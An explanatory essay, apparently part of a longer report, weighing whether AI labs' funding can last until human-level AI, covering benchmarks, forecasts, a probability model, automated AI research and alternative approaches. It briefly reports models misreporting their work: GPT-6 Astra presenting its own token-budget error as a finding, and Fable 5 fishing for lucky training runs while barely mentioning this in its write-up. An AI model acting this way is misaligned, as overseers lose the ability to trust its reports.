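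The companies paying for AI are much richer than the new telecom carriers, which had little income of their own. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta earn large profits from other businesses, though they now borrow much more than they did. Those profits don't protect them completely. Britain's older railways were also profitable, but they lost much of that profit after they joined the railway expansion by building branches and buying other lines.

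AI equipment is also used more heavily than fibre was. Nearly all of Oracle's AI chips were in use in September 2026, compared with 5% of American fibre in 2001, although some chips may still be in warehouses. AI revenue is growing much faster than railway revenue did. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic will rise about fivefold in 2026, whereas British railways took seven years to increase theirs two and a half times.

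Odlyzko judged the railways by whether the economy had room for the revenue that investors needed, which was over 10% of British output within about six years. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI and Anthropic together need about $2.8tn in revenue a year by 2036, or between 2% and 3% of today's world output. That isn't absurd for a technology that could do a large part of the world's mental work. However, the revenue would have to go to two companies, and Global Crossing failed because it could not keep its rivals out. Odlyzko himself dislikes the comparison with railways because, as he tells Harford, people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

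A crash could do a lot of damage even if the boom is smaller than the railway mania. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) compares AI with six earlier investment booms outside housing, in sectors such as mining, oil, commercial property and technology.

Growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when those booms ended. The largest slowdown followed the dotcom boom, although that boom was small relative to the economy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) concludes from the telecom bust that an AI crash is not inevitable, but that the infrastructure might not stay useful if one happened.

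The main difference between the AI winters and a possible crash today is who pays for the work. In the 1970s AI had almost no customers, so a few officials could end most of the field's funding. Today revenue from customers covers nearly all of Anthropic's spending, but less than half of OpenAI's. If investors became as pessimistic about AI as Lighthill was, Anthropic could continue most of its work on its sales alone, while OpenAI would have to cut its spending by more than half.

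## Could human-level AI arrive before the money runs out?

The labs might build human-level AI with money they have already raised if it is only a few years away, but if it is decades away, they would need investors to keep funding them through several market swings. The evidence on how close they are is mixed, mainly because AI has improved much faster at work that a computer can check than at work that takes judgement.

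### What models can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Claude had far outpaced him by the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

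The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human evaluators compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its cheaper Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

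Better tools account for some of the early rise. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a set-up with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing per project, and a second AI agent that criticises the first one's work like a demanding client.

A higher success rate can make AI worth using even if it still fails most of the time. Suppose a job takes a professional ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and the professional starts from scratch if the attempt fails. With a success rate of 15.8%, the job takes 10.4 hours of human time on average (2 + 0.842 × 10), which is more than without the AI. At 41.3%, it takes 7.9 hours. The break-even point is 20%, which the best agents passed in the second half of 2026.

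Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and got less impressive results. In October the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements for employees. They still failed, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for changes (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one experiment GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models.

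Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 reached about 82% in the November round, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work. However, the test makes AI look worse than it is, because Epoch had already removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did well enough. Epoch now partly automates that step.

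Inventing something new seems to be harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. The target was a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models that had probably read about the human method couldn't fully match it.

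This experiment involved only one human method, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. But when the AI company Prime Intellect ran its own research agents, it also found that none produced a fundamentally new method.

METR has begun to test judgement directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer, more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

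### Why LLMs might stop short

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence, thinks models generalise much worse than people. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests. A classmate who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well would probably have the better career. Labs train models on huge numbers of tasks that resemble the tests, so their test scores overstate how well they will do on other tasks. Sutskever concluded that bigger training runs would not be enough without new ideas. He still expected AI that learns like a person within five to twenty years.

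Results since then partly support him. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that models can go far beyond their training data, since nobody had a solution to train them on. But in mathematics a model can try many ideas and keep those that pass the check, whereas a strategy it plans for a company can be tried only once and may take years to evaluate.

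Current models also do not really learn on the job. A model's internal numbers stay fixed once training ends. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but it does not improve with practice as a new employee does over six months. Labs partly make up for this by releasing new versions often, but each new version is the same for every customer and doesn't learn how a particular office works.

Reliability is hardest to achieve on long jobs. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a job of n steps with probability

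pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. METR found in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people 3 hours and 6 minutes 80% of the time. If failures were equally likely at every moment of the work, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take people about eight minutes. Models notice and fix many of their mistakes, so they can do better than this calculation implies. But an employer who cannot trust a model to report its failures still has to check all its work.

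Marcus thinks the problem is the design of LLMs. He argues that they work well on cases close to their training data but become unreliable on cases that differ too much from it. More data covers more cases, but new ones keep arising. He also argues that LLMs have no explicit model of the world to check their writing against, so they can state falsehoods fluently.

Mathematical proofs are weaker evidence against Marcus than they seem. Lean is a system of explicit symbols and rules, and Marcus has argued since 2025 that LLMs connected to such tools are a form of the neurosymbolic AI he recommends. If so, the labs have been moving towards his approach while he predicted they would fail. He would then be right about pure LLMs but too pessimistic about the companies that build them.

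### Earlier predictions of a wall

Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots could answer such questions about a year later. In November 2024, after reports that OpenAI's next model had disappointed, Marcus wrote that diminishing returns were confirmed. He had a point about pretraining, but labs had just started using reinforcement learning on a large scale, and overall progress sped up.

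In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People still quote that figure, but the researchers answered when reasoning models were only a few months old, so we can't tell from it what they think now. They may also have been right about scaling up the approaches of the time, because labs have since changed their methods as well as scaling them.

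Many people who expected rapid progress also underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours, although the uncertainty range ran from 5 to 66 hours. By March she considered her forecast much too low, for reasons she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

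Forecasters tend to revise their AGI timelines in response to the latest models. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that nearly all the forecasters it tracks moved their forecasts later during 2025, and that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A few disappointing models could push forecasts later again.

Predictions that LLMs would soon stop improving have failed repeatedly, but that doesn't show they will reach human level. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share METR's chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace knowledge workers, when the chart covers only software tasks. We still don't know whether models can develop good judgement on tasks where nobody can check it quickly, or learn a new job from a little experience.

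### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.) The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI. A system on sale to the public must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

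| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as defined above | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | the same | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Ege Erdil | full automation of work | median 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |

The panel's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, but the typical expert gives a 20% chance that it won't. On that assumption, the experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance on AGI by 2065. If we include the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, their overall median moves to about 2057.

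The panel's short-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, and Mythos Preview nearly reached that before the survey closed. Experts expected models to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030. The task length METR measures has recently been doubling about every four months, and at that rate a model would go from three hours to eight in less than six months. These are only software tasks, though, and the panel's definition of AGI covers every office job.

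In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He had long considered the lack of on-the-job learning a major obstacle, but he changed his forecast because AI had progressed so fast in mathematics.

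Erdil, an economist and AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, in a debate on Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, November 2026). He expects it to take longer.

Some of the disagreement is about what "human-level AI" means. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He excludes work with other people and acknowledges that this leaves out most actual jobs. The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading lab would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI could pass that milestone and still be far from outperforming the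 best tenth of lawyers and managers.

### A race between human-level AI and a funding collapse

We can turn these dates into a rough chance that human-level AI arrives first. Here a funding collapse means that investors stop paying for bigger training runs across the whole industry, so OpenAI's failure alone would not count. Suppose human-level AI arrives at a constant rate of h per year and a collapse at a constant rate of q. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(h + q)t), and adding up the chances that AI arrives first at each moment gives

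P(AI comes first) = h / (h + q)

If an event has a constant yearly rate, that rate is 0.69 divided by the median wait in years. The superforecasters' median of 2047 is 21 years away, so h, the rate for human-level AI, is 3.3% a year. If q, the rate for the money running out, is 10%, the probability that AI comes first is 3.3 / 13.3, or about 25%. If the median is four years away, as Patel's forecast roughly implies, h is 17.3% and the probability is 63% with the same q.

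| Median arrival of human-level AI | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 years (experts, including the chance of no AGI by 2100) | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| 21 years (superforecasters, if AGI arrives by 2100) | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 14 years (Erdil) | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 years (Patel) | 78% | 63% | 46% |

Nobody knows q, the chance that funding runs out in a given year. If it is 10%, the median time until the money runs out is about seven years. The British railway boom and the American telecom boom each lasted about five years, which would suggest a rate nearer 20%. But the rate may be lower for AI, because today's largest spenders can fall back on their other businesses.

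A constant rate doesn't fit every forecast well either. Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is about twice what a constant rate with a median of 2040 implies. Allowing for that raises his figure from 33% to about 37% when q is 10%.

The main problem with the formula is that h and q depend on each other. Better models bring in more revenue and impress investors, so rapid progress makes a collapse less likely. If models stop improving, human-level AI will take longer to arrive and investors are more likely to leave.

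Suppose h is equally likely to be 17.3% (fast progress) or 2% (slow progress). If q is 10% either way, AI comes first 40% of the time. If q is instead 5% when progress is fast and 15% when it is slow, the overall chance rises slightly, to 45%, but the gap between the two cases widens, with AI coming first 78% of the time if progress is fast and 12% if it is slow. So learning how fast AI is progressing would tell us more than a better estimate of the average funding risk.

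Technical progress doesn't always reassure investors. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis two weeks after the worst day for AI shares in the autumn slump. Investors were worried about debt and returns, and a proof does little to improve either. More spending can also speed up research while leaving the labs with bigger bills.

Labs would still do research after a collapse, so losing this race would delay human-level AI without necessarily preventing it.

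### AI that speeds up its own development

Anthropic is betting that its models will do more and more of the work of building their successors. Mowshowitz, who read the company's prospectus closely, concludes that this "closing the loop" is its core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar aim, with Altman expecting an automated AI researcher by 2028.

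Automating research could turn a lab's loss into a profit. A lab whose current model earns $2bn after inference costs loses $1bn if the successor costs $3bn to develop. If AI systems doing the research could produce the same successor for $1.5bn, the lab would make $0.5bn instead. But its rivals have AI researchers too, and every lab will be tempted to spend the savings on a better model, so automation may not raise any lab's profits. A lab that didn't automate its research would still fall behind, which makes Anthropic's warning plausible.

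There is some evidence that research is already speeding up. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks until late October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. That would mean AI alone had raised the pace about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

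If human-level AI would take eight years at the old pace, it would take 4.2 years at 1.9 times that pace. With q at 10%, this speedup would raise the chance of human-level AI arriving before a funding collapse from 46% to 62%.

But outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The result also surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one.) Mowshowitz also cites the writer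 Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

OpenAI reports that its coding agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and that it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" (relayed in Linford (2026), *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*). Workdays measure how much the agents do, which can grow much faster than useful results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a more concrete achievement, in which Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, according to the same article.

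Self-improvement also needs chips. Chan and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute could limit the acceleration. Suppose half of a project's time goes on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking and coding took no time, it would go only twice as fast. AI could help by choosing better experiments, so researchers need fewer, but models are still weak at picking promising ideas. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is also sceptical about self-improving AI.

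Automated research makes each chip more valuable to a lab, which gives the lab a reason to buy even more chips. The lab therefore still depends on its investors.

### Do the labs need human-level AI to stay solvent?

Anthropic probably doesn't need human-level AI to support its compute contracts. It would need $235bn of yearly revenue, which is about 2% of what American employers pay in wages and salaries. Models that save a little time in many jobs could plausibly earn that much worldwide. In the freelance example, an AI that fails 59% of the time still saves the professional 2.1 hours per job, worth $105 at $50 an hour.

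OpenAI's plans are riskier, but they depend on sales growing quickly. Better coding tools and advertising might bring in more cash in 2027, while an AI that could replace a lawyer in 2035 would come too late to help.

The labs' valuations are harder to justify without something close to human-level AI. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI and Anthropic together need about $2.8tn of revenue a year by 2036, or roughly a fifth of today's American wages and salaries. Customers seem unlikely to pay that much for tools that only help their staff. If investors stopped expecting human-level AI, Anthropic's shares would probably fall a long way while the company kept paying its bills. OpenAI would be in more danger because it still depends on selling new shares.

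Even a lab that reached human-level AI might not survive. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI could cost five times as much as the people it replaces, and few employers would pay that unless they needed the work done unusually fast. If the cost of a given ability kept falling five- to tenfold a year, AGI would cost no more than human labour within about a year. A lab with only six months of cash left would need investors to fund it until then. If several labs had built human-level AI, competition between them might also pass most of the gains on to customers.

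## Are other approaches to human-level AI short of money?

If LLMs stopped improving, how long human-level AI was delayed would depend on whether another approach was ready to take over. Marcus and Goertzel think the boom has starved the alternatives of money. Four start-ups working on them each raised about $1bn in 2026, so the best-known rivals do have money. But the six companies in the table below raised only $4.5bn between them, about as much as Anthropic spent on research every twelve weeks in the first half of the year.

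### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. He says a world model lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). LeCun thinks LLMs are useful but will never reach real intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

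LeCun usually estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^14 bytes in total. An LLM trained on 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each gets about 6 × 10^13 bytes. Most of what a child sees is repetitive, though LeCun replies that a system can learn to predict only what has some regularity. It is harder for him to explain why blind children also learn to reason well, with far less data.

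His proposed design is called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). It works in three steps.

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a short list of numbers, z_t.
2. A predictor takes z_t and a possible action, a_t, and predicts the list for the next image.
3. Training reduces the gap between this prediction and the real next list, z_{t+1}.

In simplified form, training minimises

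‖predictor(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · R

The encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving all images the same numbers. The penalty R prevents this by forcing the numbers to spread out, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The system never has to predict individual pixels, so a robot pouring coffee can ignore the leaves of a plant behind the cup. To plan, the system simulates many sequences of actions and picks the one it predicts will end closest to the goal.

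The clearest result of 2026 comes from *LeWorldModel*, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun. Its model has only 15 million adjustable numbers and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, does about as well on simulated control tasks, and reliably detects physically implausible events. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for an earlier model from Meta, which took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a pixel-generating system took four minutes. In October, *LeWAM* (2026) added a component that proposes promising actions, so the planner spends less time on bad ones.

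These are small systems for short tasks. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's own circle show current models are still brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Rabbat, AMI's head of world models, as saying that AMI was still in a "research and building phase" in September.

Fei-Fei Li's World Labs builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes. Its latest, Atlas, came out in November and turns images into worlds that users can explore and edit, according to World Labs. Atlas is closer to a product than anything from AMI, but further from human-level AI. World Labs has pointed out that models that generate interactive video capture only what a viewer would see. A generated city may look flawless from above but fall apart when somebody tries to drive through it, according to *Scaling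 works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* in the newsletter Transformer. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has founded a company called Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. He wants AI agents to keep learning from their own experience for as long as they are in use. He thinks LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's podcast page about the company.

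One obstacle is that neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. In experiments published in Nature in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The network kept learning when they used continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a few of the network's least useful units to random values. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills, "totally curable" with related ideas. But the experiments tested how well networks learn new tasks, which is a different problem from remembering old ones.

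David Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build superintelligence from trial and error alone, without human examples. A standard rule for this kind of learning is

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the agent's estimate of how good situation s is, r is any immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% after the next move. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. After millions of games, the estimates become very good. Silver's AlphaZero beat the best chess programs this way.

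Chess suits the method because every game ends with a clear result. In most jobs, an agent that starts from nothing would almost never succeed by chance. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, random attempts succeed once in 10^20 tries. LLMs avoid this problem by learning from human text first. Ineffable has no product yet, so the best recent evidence is its staff's earlier work. At DeepMind in 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues had a program discover its own learning rule, which beat human-designed rules on 57 Atari games.

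### Program search, explicit rules and the brain

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, co-founded Ndea to develop program search. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A search system tries programs built from simple operations, such as "rotate" or "fill with blue", and gives priority to short programs that fit all the examples.

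With 50 possible operations, there are about 10^17 ten-step programs, an example of Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. Chollet proposes using a neural network to suggest promising operations. If it narrows the 50 options to five at every step, about 10 million ten-step programs remain.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tested how well search works without a neural network. Their program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That is impressive for two independent authors, but Google's LLM-based Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February, at a vastly higher cost per puzzle.

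Marcus prefers a broader approach, neurosymbolic AI. For example, a neural network might suggest an answer and a program with explicit rules might check it. The start-up Unreasonable Labs combines LLMs with a changing graph of concepts, because its co-founder Yuan Cao doubts that LLMs alone can produce truly new ideas. The company says its system suggested a 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing that was strong, flexible and light. When two people at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it suggested a similar design. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Lean's community certified it in November. That is a far stronger result for neurosymbolic AI, if we accept Marcus's view that an LLM working with Lean is neurosymbolic.

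Goertzel wants to combine several methods in one system. His Hyperon project stores knowledge in a large shared graph that logical reasoning, program search and neural networks can all read and change. For example, a neural network might record an 80% chance that an animal in a photo has webbed feet. If the graph also contains a rule that 90% of web-footed animals swim, a logic program can calculate a 72% chance that the animal has webbed feet and swims. Goertzel hopes that when one method gets stuck, another can help. So far, the case for Hyperon rests more on its design than on test scores.

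Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded in late 2025, wants to train AI with much less data and compute. People show that this is possible. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, which is 200,000 times less than the 20 trillion tokens in LeCun's comparison.

### Rich start-ups with a small share

Ineffable's $1.1bn was the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Flapping Airplanes quadrupled its valuation between January and October (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The figure for World Labs comes from Dina (2026, *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*), and the figure for Odyssey comes from Dotson (2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*).

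| Company | Approach | Raised in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | learning by trial and error | $1.1bn | Kahn |
| AMI Labs | world models | $1.03bn | Tech Times |
| World Labs | world models | $1bn | Dina |
| Flapping Airplanes | learning from less data | $1bn | Stanciuc |
| Odyssey | world models | $310m | Dotson |
| Unreasonable Labs | neurosymbolic AI | $13.5m | Transformer |

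If these six companies spend their $4.5bn over three years, that comes to $1.5bn a year. Anthropic's research spending was running at $19.4bn a year in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's was about $15bn a year in the months before GPT-5. The six companies would be spending about 4% as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, and less if OpenAI's research spending has grown since 2025, as it almost certainly has.

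Other approaches get a small share of the money, but the total is so large that their share can still pay for serious research. $1bn would pay for 24 runs like GPT-4's final training run, which cost about $41m, but only two at the $500m that current frontier models cost. If world models are at the stage of GPT-2, which cost $50,000 to train, their developers have far more money than OpenAI needed to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Data may be harder for them to get than money. World models need videos of ordinary tasks from the point of view of the person doing them, and start-ups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

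The money is also very unevenly distributed. World models received over half of the $4.5bn, and Unreasonable Labs got 0.3%. Goertzel's SingularityNET raised $36m in a sale of digital tokens in 2017, a large sum for a research project at the time but less than 4% of what LeCun has raised. So the complaint about lack of money is fair for explicit rules and hybrid systems, unless LLMs that use tools such as Lean count as neurosymbolic, which would make neurosymbolic AI the best-funded approach of all.

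### How a good idea can lose

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea often wins because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if a rival idea is better. Neural networks long lost out for this reason. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, a team from Stanford and Nvidia trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips. Hooker also discusses capsule networks, a design by Geoffrey Hinton's group. Two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, had found that these ran slowly because chips and software were specialised for the operations in ordinary networks.

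Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the arithmetic that an LLM needs. If the LLM uses 40% of a chip's capacity and the new method only 2%, the new method still takes twice as long. A researcher might give up on it, even though it would be much faster than the LLM on a chip designed for it.

Hooker's evidence is a set of historical cases, so we can't use it to estimate how many good ideas have lost this way. Her argument applies to some alternatives much more than others. LeCun, Li and Silver all use neural networks that run well on Nvidia's chips. Silver's company, Ineffable, will run its systems on Nvidia hardware at Google Cloud, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). A graph like Goertzel's suits these chips badly because a program has to jump between distant pieces of memory. Li still sees a hardware problem, and one reason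 she gave for selling World Labs to the chip maker AMD was that AI is inefficient without a dedicated hardware effort.

An early lead can also keep growing by itself. The economist Brian Arthur showed this in 1989 with a simple model. Applied to AI, it says that a researcher gets more out of an approach if many others already use it, because there are more tools, data and colleagues:

benefit of approach A = a + r · n_A

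Here a is the approach's own merit for that researcher, n_A is the number of people using it, and r is the value of each additional user. Someone who thinks B is better by a margin m will still choose A once n_A − n_B is greater than m / r. If every 1,000 users add one point of value and B's supporters rate it five points higher, they will join A once it is more than 5,000 users ahead, and from then on everybody joins A.

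In Arthur's model, early chance events can decide which approach wins, so the winner may be the worse one. But the model leaves out people who start companies because they think the majority is wrong. AI has stubborn scientists who might do this and rich investors who might fund them. Neural networks eventually displaced systems of explicit rules, even though those systems had once had most of the funding.

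### Jobs, chips and the range of research

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs in North America going into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. American government agencies outside defence spent $1.5bn on academic AI research in 2021, an amount Anthropic now spends on research every four weeks.

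The loss of teachers may matter even more. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left North American universities for companies, the students they left behind founded fewer AI start-ups. But in 2026, senior people have also been leaving the large labs to work on alternatives. LeCun left Meta after 12 years, and Kahn reports that four of Ineffable's six new "cofounders" used to work with Silver at DeepMind. O'Brien reports that Louis Castricato, a doctoral student, left Brown University to start a world-model company because he thought LLM research had become "just applications".

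Academics still have few chips. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in 2024, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. The team also used careful engineering to reproduce a billion-parameter model in 18 days on four chips, when its developers had used 64 chips for three days.

Some AI research is cheap. Five hours of training for LeCun's small world model costs about $45 at the early December rent of $8.92 an hour for an Nvidia B200. But small experiments can miss ideas that work best at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with compute. A university group that compared two designs on four chips might reject the one that would work better on 40,000.

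To find out whether all this has narrowed AI research, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI preprints in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). One of their measures was

D = Σ p_i · p_j · d_ij

where p_i is topic i's share of the papers and d_ij is how different topics i and j are. D is high when papers are spread over many unlike topics. If half of all papers were about logic and half about neural networks, with a distance of 1 between them, D would be 0.5. With a split of 10% and 90%, it would be 0.18.

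One study found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in the years before 2020, even though the field was expanding rapidly. It also found that papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones, concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and compute, and were more influential.

The study came out before ChatGPT, and LLMs attract researchers much more strongly now. Rajiv Movva and colleagues studied about 17,000 preprints on LLMs and found that half of the first authors in 2023 had come from other parts of computer science. Joint work between companies and universities was mostly on topics that companies favoured. But the companies' share of LLM papers fell in 2023, largely because Google and other big firms published less. Since their study covers only LLM papers, it can't show whether the newcomers' old fields shrank.

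A topic's share of AI papers can fall while the number of papers about it grows. If logic went from 10% of 10,000 papers a year to 2% of 100,000, the number of logic papers would rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The evidence supports Marcus and Goertzel's claim that attention has become concentrated, but it doesn't show that fewer people work on the alternatives than before.

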